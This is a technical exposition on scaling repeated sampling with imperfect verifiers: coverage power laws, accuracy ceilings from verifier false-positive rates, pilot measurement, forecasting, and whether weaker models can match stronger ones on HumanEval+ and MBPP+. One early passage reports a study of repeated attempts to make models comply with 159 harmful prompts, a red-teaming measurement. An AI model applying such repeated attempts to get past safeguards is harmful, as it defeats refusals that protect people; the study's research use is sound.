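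Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential improvement on every problem can produce a power law when averaged over problems. Easy problems are solved within a few samples, so the failures that remain after n samples come mostly from problems with a base rate below about $1/n$. How fast the average improves therefore depends on how many very hard problems there are.

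The simplest case is a benchmark whose base rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing every time is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is 9% at ten samples and 1% at a hundred. On a single problem with $p = 0.2$, the chance of failure is 11% at ten samples and about two in ten billion at a hundred.

In general, suppose the density of base rates near zero behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large n, the negative logarithm of average coverage then behaves like $C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in coverage implies this shape of density near zero. When $b$ is smaller, more problems are very hard and coverage rises more slowly with n. With $b = 0.5$, cutting the share of unsolved problems by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many samples.

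They checked this on the MATH samples that Brown's group drew from the Pythia models, and on repeated attempts to make commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful prompts. Success on individual problems and prompts improved exponentially, as the formula predicts. Attacks on Llama 3 8B were an exception that supports the explanation. Their success rate rose faster than any power law, and the data contained no group of very resistant prompts, because every prompt succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.

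### How fast accuracy approaches the ceiling

Verified accuracy doesn't necessarily approach its limit as slowly as coverage does. Iyengar's bound for a single problem also applies to a benchmark. If the false-positive rate is at least some $f_0 > 0$ on every problem, the gap between accuracy and the benchmark ceiling is at most $(1-\min(t, f_0))^n$ times that ceiling. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially with $n$, however many hard problems the benchmark contains, because the verifier soon accepts an answer on those too, usually a wrong one.

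The approach can be much slower if $f$ is close to zero on many problems. With $f = 0$ everywhere, verified accuracy is simply coverage with $tp$ in place of $p$, so it follows the same power law. In between, Iyengar assumes that the share of problems with a false-positive rate below $x$ is at most $Kx^a$, for all $x$ up to some $x_0$, and derives

$$\text{gap after } n \text{ samples} \;\le\; (1-t)^n + K\,\Gamma(a+1)\,n^{-a} + e^{-nx_0}$$

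The middle term dominates for large $n$. If $t = 0.9$ and false-positive rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, then $K = 5$ and $a = 1$, and the bound is about $5/n$. The gap is then at most about 5 percentage points at 100 samples and 0.5 at 1,000. The true gap may close faster, because a low $f$ delays acceptance only on problems where correct answers are also rare.

The public tests of CodeContests are a real example of the slow kind. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against these tests, using the full test suites as the true answer, and found a false-positive rate of zero on most problems and a high one on a few, though a measured zero can hide a small positive rate. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points with each fourfold increase in budget, from 2.9% at 4 units per problem to 7.1% at 16, 11.0% at 64 and 15.3% at 256, with no sign of levelling off. One unit is one sample from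 the 8-billion-parameter model, and samples from larger models count as more. Iyengar's planner could choose a different mix of models at each budget, so the rise is not due only to more samples.

### Forecasting from a small run

Large runs are expensive, so people fit a curve to a small one and extend it. A power law, $\exp(-an^{-b})$, is a poor choice for verified accuracy because it wrongly tends to 100% as n grows, whatever the constants. In the benchmark of easy and hard problems above, accuracy is 18.0% at one sample, 46.5% at eight and 49.9% at 32. At 8,192 samples the true accuracy is 50.1%, but a power law through the first two points predicts 95%, and one through the last two predicts 62%.

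Iyengar tested this by taking 32 samples per problem and forecasting accuracy at every larger number up to 8,192, on MATH and CodeContests with a simulated verifier. The power law's average error was 7.6 percentage points. A model that estimates the spread of base rates and the verifier's error rates, and then averages the success formula over problems, had an average error of 1.9 points. The simulated verifier fits that model's assumptions by construction, and the advantage was much smaller with real tests:

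| What the forecast covers | Largest n | Iyengar's model: average error (points) | Power law: average error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy, CodeContests public tests | 8,192 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy, HumanEval tests | about 128 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| Accuracy, SWE-bench Verified, judge with a pass mark | 16 | 2.74 | 6.70 |
| Accuracy, SWE-bench Verified, highest score wins | 16 | 3.28 | 1.58 |
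| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The power law does better on coverage, which has no ceiling set by the verifier. It also does better on top-score selection, where the forecast depends on the few highest scores and a small run contains few of those. Fitting the power law to coverage and using the result to forecast accuracy is much worse, with errors of 6 to 24 points for real verifiers.

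Even for coverage, the data violate ordinary regression's assumptions of independence and equal variance. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the points on a coverage curve all come from the same samples and have different variances. A fit to a short run can also follow the wrong trend. If the share of unsolved problems is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly, the fast term dominates at small n and the slow one at large n.

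Their alternative is to fit the distribution of base rates directly. It models each problem's base rate as a draw from a beta distribution, and the number of correct samples as binomial given that rate. The fit chooses the two beta parameters that make the observed counts most likely, and averaging $1-(1-p)^n$ over the fitted distribution then gives the coverage. The method also allocates more of the sampling budget to hard problems, since it makes little difference to coverage at large n whether an easy problem has a base rate of 0.25 or 0.75. In their tests, it forecast coverage at least as well as the older methods at every budget.

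In Iyengar's coverage result, by contrast, the power law did slightly better than a beta distribution. This may be because Iyengar's pilot, unlike the other one, took the same number of samples from every problem. A beta distribution also cannot represent a group of problems that are truly impossible. When Iyengar forecast how many SWE-bench Verified issues a growing pool of agent systems would resolve, the beta version had an average error of 3.8 points. Allowing some issues to have a base rate of exactly zero reduced the error to 2.2 points, a statistical tie with the power law's 1.9.

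Estimating each problem's ceiling from its own few samples is usually less accurate than using a fitted distribution. On CodeContests, its average error was 5.54 points, twice that of the power law. A problem with no correct answers in 32 samples gets an estimated base rate of zero, although its true rate could easily be 1% or 2%.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *ROC-n-reroll* and prove that accuracy at high compute generally cannot be predicted from observations at low compute. Accuracy on each problem depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the pass mark changes, and a small run may provide little information about the part of the curve that matters at high compute. Iyengar's forecasts avoid some of this difficulty because the pilot records both whether each sample is correct and the verifier's verdict,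 so it measures false acceptances directly. It can still miss rare ones. With $f = 0.01$, 32 wrong samples contain no false acceptance 72% of the time.

### Verifiers that are more lenient on easy problems

Measuring one pair of error rates for the whole benchmark and letting only the base rate vary is a simplification that failed on SWE-bench Verified. The verifier was a language model that read each proposed patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. It was more lenient on easy issues. Issues that the agent solved more often also received higher scores on average, with a correlation of 0.59.

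Iyengar compared two models of this verifier, each fitted to between two and six attempts per issue and used to forecast accuracy at up to 16. The version with one true-positive rate and no link between false acceptances and difficulty had an average error of 5.35 points. When each issue had its own base rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, with correlations between the three, the error fell to 2.74 points. The choice of model also changed a decision. Used to pick the judge's pass mark, the simpler version chose one that was too strict at 16 attempts. Over all the numbers of attempts tested, its choices cost an average of 2.36 points of accuracy compared with the best pass mark in hindsight, against 0.33 points for the more detailed version. (Judge panels on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show a similar link between leniency and difficulty.)

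On CodeContests, however, the simpler model had the lower error, 2.13 points against 2.64 for the detailed model, probably because separate rates for each problem are hard to estimate from a small run. Iyengar suggests fitting both models to half of the pilot samples, using each to forecast accuracy at the full pilot size, and keeping the one whose forecast is closer to the observed accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, this automatic choice had an average error of 3.45 points, worse than always using the detailed model but well below the simpler model's 5.35.

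## Measuring the verifier's error rates

A running system records which answers the verifier accepted, but not which answers were correct. The base rate and the two error rates therefore have to come from a pilot, in which someone marks a batch of samples by a more reliable method and compares the marks with the verifier's verdicts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose problems like those the system will face, including the hard ones.
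2. Draw several samples per problem from the model that will do the work, with the same prompt and settings. Iyengar typically uses between 8 and 64.
3. Run the verifier on every sample and record its verdict.
4. Mark every sample as correct or wrong by a standard stricter than the verifier.
5. For each problem, count the accepted and rejected samples of each kind, estimate $p$, $t$ and $f$, and calculate the ceiling with a margin of error.

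Some verifiers also return "uncertain". *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect fabricated citations, excludes these verdicts when it calculates error rates for language-model verifiers, which makes the verifiers that abstain look more accurate than they are. First-accepted selection draws another answer after an uncertain verdict, so the verdict should count as a rejection.

Suppose the 100 samples in the running example were a real pilot for one problem. The verifier accepted 18 correct samples and 8 wrong ones, so the estimated ceiling is 18/26, or 69%. The natural logarithm of the odds 18/8 has a standard error of about

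$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{18}+\frac{1}{8}} = 0.42$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to probabilities gives a 95% interval from 49% to 84%, which is wide for a hundred marked samples.

This calculation uses only accepted samples, and the acceptance rate can be measured without marking, so someone who only wants the ceiling on one problem doesn't need to mark the rejected samples. But marks on accepted samples alone are not enough to estimate $t$ and $f$ separately, so they can't be used to predict how the same verifier would perform at another base rate. Accepted samples are also scarce on hard problems. With $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, a pilot of 32 samples contains 0.6 accepted answers on average.

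When a problem has no accepted samples, its ceiling could be anything from 0% to 100%. Stroebl and colleagues found many such problems for one weak model, even after drawing 1,000 samples per problem. They calculated the benchmark ceiling twice, once using 0% for these problems and once using 100%. If a tenth of the problems have no accepted samples, the two results differ by 10 percentage points.

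### Marking by a stricter standard

If the same tests serve as verifier and grader, every accepted sample counts as correct and every rejected one as wrong. The pilot then gives $t = 100\%$, $f = 0$ and a ceiling of 100% on every problem with at least one accepted sample, however poor the tests are. In the running example, all 26 accepted samples would count as correct, and a pilot of any size would put the ceiling at 100% instead of the real 69%. Stroebl and colleagues avoided this in their programming experiment by using the original tests to choose the submission and larger test suites to grade it.

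The stricter standard can also have faults. On 28 tasks in MBPP+, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, whichever model had written it. Stroebl and colleagues traced this mainly to a comparison function that crashed on large numbers. They removed these tasks because correct programs would otherwise have counted as false acceptances. They also removed 29 tasks from MBPP+ and 14 from HumanEval+ on which some programs passed the larger suite but failed the original tests. Removing this second group made little difference to their results, but it means that $t$ is 100% in their data by construction.

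Even a small grading error can distort $f$ on easy problems, where wrong samples are few. Suppose a problem has $p = 0.9$, $t = 0.9$ and a true $f$ of 1%, and the grader marks 1% of correct samples as wrong, regardless of the verifier's verdict. The measured $f$ is then about 8%. This lowers the estimated ceiling on that problem by only one point, but applying the 8% to a hard problem would give a badly wrong estimate.

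A language model used in place of a human marker can miss some of the wrong answers that a verifier accepts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts and language-model judges both re-marked answers that a verifier had accepted, and the judges underestimated how many were wrong. The share of wrong answers was also higher on problems that had needed more attempts, so a pilot made up of easy problems will underestimate that share on harder ones.

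The wrong answers used to test the verifier should be the generator's own mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If 20% of the generator's answers are correct, those rates limit best-of-n accuracy to 88%. But the wrong answers in that test were made by altering correct ones, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

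### How many wrong samples a small rate needs

Suppose a verifier rejects all 300 wrong samples in a pilot. If it accepts each wrong sample independently with probability $f$, the chance of this is $(1-f)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is therefore about 1%. In general, when the verifier rejects all $w$ wrong samples, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/w}$, or roughly $3/w$.

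Whether 1% is good enough depends on the base rate. The table gives the ceilings that a clean pilot guarantees at 95% confidence, assuming $t$ is known to be 0.9.

| Wrong samples, none accepted | Upper bound on f | Guaranteed ceiling, p = 0.2 | Guaranteed ceiling, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 70.3% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 88.4% | 23.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.8% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 98.7% | 75.2% |
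| 3,000 | 0.10% | 99.6% | 90.1% |

At $p = 0.01$, testing the verifier on 300 wrong samples without a false acceptance guarantees only that the ceiling is at least about 48%. Guaranteeing a ceiling of 90% takes nearly 3,000 wrong samples, and a verifier needs an $f$ well below the maximum for that ceiling to have a fair chance of accepting none of them. If its true $f$ were 0.05%, half the maximum, it would have only a 23% chance.

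Small pilots are just as uninformative when they do contain false acceptances. *HALLMARK* calculates that if a tool catches 90% of 30 fabricated citations, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 74% to 98%. So $f$ could be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and with $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$, the ceiling could be anywhere from 92% down to 46%. With only ten citations, the interval for the detection rate runs from 55% to 99.8%.

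In the running example, more than half of the uncertainty comes from estimating $f$. The variance of the log odds is $1/18 + 1/8$, or 0.181, of which $f$ accounts for 62%, $p$ for 35% and $t$ for only 3%. If extra marking is meant to pin down the ratio $t/f$, the best split between correct and wrong samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}} \;:\; \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

which is 1 to 9 for $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and about 1 to 30 when $f$ is 0.01. Nobody knows which samples are wrong before marking them, though, so on easy problems most of the marking goes on correct samples.

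Once $t$ and $f$ are known, it is possible to estimate the base rate on new problems without marking anything, by solving the acceptance-rate formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{s-f}{t-f}$$

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked whether this saves human work once the labels needed to measure $t$ and $f$ are included, and found that it usually doesn't. They paired eight models as answerers and judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Using the judge required fewer human labels than marking a random selection of answers in only 6 of 56 pairs, and in none on a second benchmark, which used images. These counts favor the judges because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and wrong samples.

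The same experiment shows why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for its error rates. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the judge would take four times as many labels as direct marking. GPT-5.5 answers 80.5% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right 80.5% of the time despite a false-positive rate of 100%.

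### Samples from the same problem

The 1% bound from 300 wrong samples assumes that the samples are independent, but wrong answers to the same problem usually aren't. For example, one HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list, and its original tests contain only integers. A program that also truncates decimals to whole numbers is wrong but passes. If a model makes that mistake 30 times in a pilot, the tests accept all 30 programs, but those acceptances are evidence of only one gap in the tests.

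Survey statisticians handle this by converting the sample count into an effective number. With $w$ wrong samples in groups of $m$ per problem, and a correlation $\rho$ between verdicts within a problem, the effective number is about

$$\frac{w}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a pilot uses 300 wrong samples, 30 from each of ten problems, and the verdicts on each problem are always identical, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective number is 10. If the verifier accepts none of the samples, the pilot then shows only that $f$ is below 26%. The reinforcement-learning study mentioned earlier measured a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group of answers. If that correlation applied here, the effective number would be 18 and the upper bound about 15%. The formula is a rough guide when the verifier accepts no wrong samples. With one wrong sample from each of 300 different problems, the same result would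 put the upper bound at 1%.

For a fixed marking budget, spreading the samples over many problems, with few on each, gives the best estimate of the average $f$. But the benchmark ceiling also depends on how $f$ varies between problems, and measuring that variation requires at least two wrong samples on many of them.

Partial pooling, also called empirical Bayes, is a way of getting usable estimates for single problems from such thin data. It fits a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the problems' false-positive rates, as the coverage forecasts did for base rates. If the verifier accepted $a$ of a problem's $w$ wrong samples, the estimate for that problem is

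$$\frac{\alpha + a}{\alpha+\beta+w}$$

This estimate lies between the problem's own rate and the average over all problems, and it gets closer to the problem's own rate as $w$ grows. Iyengar uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1.8$ for a simulated verifier, which gives an average of 10% and the following estimates.

| Wrong samples | Accepted | Problem's own rate | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
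| 0 | 0 | none | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 64% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 94% |

Three rejections are weak evidence that the verifier never errs on a problem, and the estimate stays at 4%.

Averaging the ceiling over the plausible values of $f$ is better than putting the single estimate into the formula. For the problem with three rejections, with $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$, the single estimate of 4% gives a ceiling of 85%. The average over the fitted distribution is 89%, because $f$ is probably very close to zero and has only a small chance of being large.

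The bootstrap can give an interval for the benchmark ceiling. It draws problems from the pilot at random with replacement, keeping all of a problem's samples together, then refits the model and recalculates the ceiling. The interval is the middle 95% of the ceilings from a thousand repetitions. The bootstrap fails when the pilot contains no false acceptances, because no repetition contains any either. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) bootstraps whole pairs of related items and adds a more conservative interval for such cases. For one model with a measured success rate of zero, the conservative interval reached 21%.

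### Stronger generators and the false-positive rate

Two of the main studies seem to contradict each other about which models get more wrong answers past a verifier. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more "false positives" on HumanEval and MBPP. Iyengar finds that the false-positive rate $f$ rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. Over 17 models on HumanEval, the rank correlation between ability and $f$ is 0.97.

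Both can be right, because Stroebl and colleagues measure the wrong share. Here are 10,000 samples from each model on one problem, with Iyengar's two values of $f$, a $t$ of 100% and base rates chosen for illustration:

| | Weak model (p = 0.1) | Strong model (p = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct samples, all accepted | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong samples | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 31% |
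| Wrong samples accepted | 135 | 310 |
| Wrong share of accepted samples | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The verifier accepts the strong model's mistakes 20 times as often as the weak model's, but the strong model makes so few mistakes that its accepted answers are still more reliable. If its base rate of correct answers were below about 70%, its accepted answers would be less reliable than the weak model's.

Iyengar calls the result a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, which obscures that the two quantities move in opposite directions. Iyengar also uses the HumanEval and MBPP samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, so the agreement on those benchmarks is not independent evidence. Only CodeContests adds new data. There $f$ again rises with ability, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

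Part of the rise may occur because a strong model fails on fewer problems, and those problems may have weaker tests. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reduces this effect by comparing generators on problems that each of them got wrong at least once. Language-model verifiers still caught fewer of the stronger generators' errors. The study's explanation is that strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake, while weak models contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

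When verifiers give scores, much of the effect may come from where the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 MATH problems. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the pass mark separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, which is about what chance would give. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers higher, both right and wrong. This result comes from one pair of models in one family, so it may not hold more widely. Ordinary pass/fail tests can't be adjusted this way because they have no pass mark to reset.

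Either way, the rates need measuring again whenever the generator changes. Suppose someone replaces the weak model in the table with the strong one but keeps the old $f$ of 1.5%. They would expect 0.2% of accepted answers to be wrong, but the real figure is 3.3%. A pilot run on older generators can also give the wrong base rate. When Iyengar used the oldest SWE-bench systems as a small pilot for the newer ones, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many issues the newer systems would resolve.

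### Confidence bands for the accuracy curve

One can measure verified accuracy directly at each number of samples up to some maximum, instead of estimating error rates. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a point chosen in advance, but people pick the best point after seeing the whole curve, and the highest of 64 points is probably high partly by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, construct a band that contains the entire curve with 95% probability, so it is valid for whichever point the reader picks. They mainly study top-score selection.

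They keep the cost down by treating the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. The variance of one outcome on a randomly chosen question splits into two parts:

$$\theta(1-\theta) = \text{average of } a_i(1-a_i) + \text{variance of } a_i \text{ between questions}$$

Here $a_i$ is the system's accuracy on question $i$ and $\theta$ is the average over the list. Across their stored data, about three quarters of the variance at 64 samples came from differences between questions. Testing every question equally often removes that part of the variance. If a system always solved half the questions and never solved the rest, one pass through the list would give its exact score, whereas a random selection of questions would give a noisy estimate.

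The band can be narrower only if the method measures how much noise remains. To measure it, Sarkar and Baichoo run the whole selection procedure twice on every question, with fresh samples each time. The two results disagree with probability $2a_i(1-a_i)$, which is twice the noise on that question, so they can measure the noise by counting disagreements, without first estimating $a_i$. The test repeats these pairs of runs and stops extending a run once the band is narrow enough at the larger sample counts.

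Few samples need marking, because the submission changes only when a new sample scores higher than every earlier one. If no scores tie, the $k$-th sample has the highest score so far with probability $1/k$. A run of 64 samples therefore needs an average of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/64 \approx 4.7$ marks.

In a trial on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, obtaining a band of about ±3 percentage points over 1 to 64 samples took 79,133 answers, compared with 192,000 for a standard fixed-sample-size design. Only 6,160 of the 79,133 answers needed marking, and because many of those were identical, the grader ran only 256 times. Generating the answers cost $1.91. Top-score selection, using the model's own average log-probability as the score, raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.7%, while coverage rose to 96.0%.

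On 185 stored sets of scored answers, the method typically needed 26% fewer answers than the most efficient alternative with the same guarantee. When the required precision was looser, with a band twice as wide, it needed more answers than that alternative on every set, because its first two passes through the questions already use more than a simple design needs.

The same method should work for first-accepted selection. The method's guarantee requires only that runs on a question are independent and that the first $k$ samples determine the outcome at $k$. Each run would need at most one mark, for the first accepted sample.

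A band of this kind bounds accuracy only up to the largest number of samples tested, and it doesn't include a separate estimate of $f$. A band that ends at 64 samples therefore doesn't establish the ceiling, unless we can tell from the error rates that accuracy has already levelled off.

It also applies only to the questions on the list. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo widen it on each side by

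$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions, drawn at random from the wider population, $K$ is the largest number of samples and $\alpha$ is the extra risk of error. With 100 questions, 64 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, this adds 20 percentage points on each side. Bringing the addition down to 3 points takes more than 4,000 questions, however many samples the test draws on each.

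## Testing whether a weaker model can match one attempt by a stronger one

One can ask a stronger model once instead of sampling a weaker model many times and verifying its answers. Let $q$ be the stronger model's single-shot accuracy on the same problem. If $q$ is higher than the ceiling on the weaker model's verified accuracy, the weaker model cannot match it with any number of samples.

In odds, the weaker model's ceiling is above $q$ only if

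$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

and solving for the verifier's error rates gives the cutoff:

$$\frac{f}{t} < \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

This is the earlier formula for the highest false-positive rate that a target accuracy allows, with the stronger model's accuracy as the target. In the running example, $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$. Against a stronger model with $q = 0.75$, the right-hand side is $0.25 \times 0.333 = 0.083$, so $f$ can be at most $0.9 \times 0.083 = 0.075$. The example verifier has $f = 0.1$ and fails the test, because its ceiling is 69.2%, below the stronger model's 75%.

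When the ceiling $A$ is above $q$, the weaker model catches up after $\ln(1-q/A)/\ln(1-s)$ samples, rounded up. For the example problem this gives:

| False-positive rate (f) | Ceiling | Samples needed to reach 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 81.8% | 11 |
| 0.07 | 76.3% | 16 |
| 0.074 | 75.3% | 21 |
| 0.075 | 75.0% | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | no number is enough |

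At the cutoff of exactly 0.075, accuracy approaches 75% without reaching it. Just below the cutoff, a couple of dozen samples are enough to reach it. So if the weaker model is still behind after 30 samples on a problem like this one, it will almost certainly stay behind.

The same inequality gives the lowest base rate at which the weaker model has a chance. With $t = 0.9$:

| Stronger model's single-shot accuracy (q) | Base rate needed, f = 0.1 | Base rate needed, f = 0.01 |
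| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 52% |

If a verifier gives scores, its error rates depend on the pass mark the operator chooses. In the example, a match requires $t/f$ to be above 12, and the verifier's ratio is 9. If a higher pass mark gave $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.04$, the ratio would be 15 and the ceiling 78.9%, and the weaker model would exceed 75% at 19 samples. On a plot of $t$ against $f$, a match is possible if any part of the verifier's ROC curve lies above a line from the origin with slope 12.

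### Comparing two models over a whole benchmark

On a benchmark, the test compares the average of the weaker model's ceilings with the stronger model's average accuracy. Putting average rates into the cutoff can give the wrong answer. Suppose the stronger model is right 60% of the time on the earlier benchmark, where half the problems have a base rate of 0.38 and half 0.02. The average base rate of 0.2 gives a cutoff of $f = 0.15$, so a verifier with $f = 0.1$ seems good enough. But the benchmark ceiling with that verifier is only 50.1%, and reaching 60% would require an $f$ of about 0.047.

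Measurement error matters most when the two figures are close. The pilot of 100 samples in the previous section put the ceiling between 49% and 84%, a range too wide to tell whether the weaker model can reach 75%. For a 95% interval around 69.2% to end below 75%, the pilot would need about 220 accepted samples on that one problem, or about 840 samples in total.

On a benchmark, both models should attempt the same problems and be graded by the same stricter standard. The bootstrap can then resample whole problems and recalculate the difference between the two models' figures each time. This usually gives a narrower interval than treating the figures as independent, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

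### The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ experiment

Stroebl and colleagues made this comparison with real models in a paper first released in November 2024 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were correct.

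For older open models such as Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Code Llama, they reused 200 samples per task that the creators of the larger suites had published. They sampled Llama 3.1, Phi-3, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command models themselves, 200 times per HumanEval task and 50 times per MBPP task. Iyengar, who reanalyzed the released data, lists 50 to 1,000 samples per task on HumanEval and 20 to 50 on MBPP, so some sets seem to be smaller than the paper implies. The exclusions described in the previous section left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

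The main result is a plot of each model's single-shot accuracy (horizontal axis) against its ceiling, which is the accuracy of its programs that pass the original tests (vertical axis). On both benchmarks, the points lie close to a rising straight line across several families of models. A horizontal line marks GPT-4o's single-shot accuracy, and a model whose ceiling is below that line cannot match GPT-4o however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues say this happens "in many cases", but they identify the models only in the plot. The vertical axis starts at 0.5, which makes the differences look larger than they are (an appendix shows the full axis).

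The paper writes the ceiling as a single probability and doesn't explicitly specify whether that probability is pooled over all samples or averaged over tasks. But it sets the ceiling to 0% and then to 100% for tasks with no passing sample, which implies an average over tasks. Averaging over tasks is the right choice for this comparison.

Suppose a model's ceilings average 80% over 135 tasks and it has no passing sample on the other 15. Its average ceiling over all 150 tasks is then between 72% and 82%, so it can't match a stronger model that scores 85%, but it might match one that scores 78%. The plotted points seem to leave out the missing tasks. That probably makes the weakest models look better than they are, since a task with no passing sample is usually one that the model rarely solves.

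Bayes' rule explains part of the relation between the two axes, since weaker models would have lower ceilings even if the tests caught every model's mistakes equally often. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weak models also write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The plot can't establish that, and Iyengar found that the tests catch weak models' mistakes more often than stronger models', which counts against it. The result about GPT-4o depends only on the two accuracies, not on the explanation.

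### A worked case: Llama 3.1 8B

The paper's text gives no ceiling for individual models, but an appendix contains enough information to estimate one for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The appendix divides the tasks into an easy group (58% of tasks, base rate 0.87) and a hard group (42%, base rate 0.13), with $t = 1$ and $f = 0.25$ for both.

The ceilings are 96.4% on the easy tasks and 37.4% on the hard ones, which average to 72%. Single-shot accuracy is 56%, so sampling and testing can add at most 16 points, and five samples bring accuracy to 70%. By this estimate, the weaker model cannot match a stronger one that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt. Using average rates instead would give a ceiling of 84% and lead to the wrong conclusion that it can. The 72% figure is rough because the estimate simplifies the tasks into two groups with a single $f$.

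A weaker model can appear to match a stronger one when the measure is coverage. In a blog post, Modal (2024), a cloud-computing company, reported that repeated sampling let Llama 3.1 8B match and exceed GPT-4o on HumanEval. It measured coverage, counting answers as correct if they passed HumanEval's own tests. In the two-group estimate, at least one of ten samples passes those tests on 99% of tasks, but the system would submit a program that is actually correct on only 71%.

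Brown and colleagues found that 250 samples from a weaker model solved 56% of issues on SWE-bench Lite, while the best single-attempt system solved 43%. If all of the single-attempt system's passing patches were correct, the weaker model would be ahead only if its accepted patches were correct more than $43/56 = 77\%$ of the time, averaged over the issues it solved. The same tests selected and graded the patches, so the data don't show how often the accepted patches were correct.

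### How far the experiment generalizes

The effect comes largely from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks where fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct (70 of 150 on HumanEval and 128 of 321 on MBPP) and found a stronger relation between single-shot accuracy and ceiling. However, this criterion also selects hard tasks. If a test suite accepts all correct programs and only 5% of wrong ones, but only 20% of programs are correct, then 83% of the passing programs are correct and the task counts as poorly tested. If 95% of programs are correct, a task whose suite accepts 40% of wrong programs does not count as poorly tested.

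Removing the tasks on which the original tests rejected correct programs also makes the verifier look better than a typical one. People who deploy such a system rarely have human-written tests for each new task, and tests written by a language model may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues didn't evaluate model-written tests or check whether the models had seen the original tests in training, which could make wrong programs more likely to pass.

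They assume that a program is correct if it passes the larger suite, and they point out that the gap between the two suites would otherwise be even bigger. That is true, but the effect on the comparison with GPT-4o is less clear. Errors that the larger suite misses would lower both GPT-4o's single-shot accuracy and the weaker model's ceiling, and the outcome would depend on which fell further.

All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Iyengar's reanalysis of October 2026 uses the same samples, and its strongest model is GPT-4o. The inequality holds for models of any age, but finding out which models fall below the line requires new measurements for each generation and each verifier.

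### What a better verifier changes

According to the abstract, no amount of sampling lets weaker models match "a sufficiently strong model". Taken literally, this is true of any system whose accuracy ceiling is below 100%, because one can always imagine a model with higher single-shot accuracy. The informative result is that GPT-4o, an existing model, already scored above several of the weaker models' ceilings with these particular tests.

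Better tests would raise those ceilings. In the two-group estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, cutting $f$ from 25% to 12% would raise the ceiling from 72% to about 80%, and cutting $f$ to about 4% would raise the ceiling to 90%. With a perfect proof checker, the cutoff disappears for every problem the weaker model can solve at all, though it may need an enormous number of samples.

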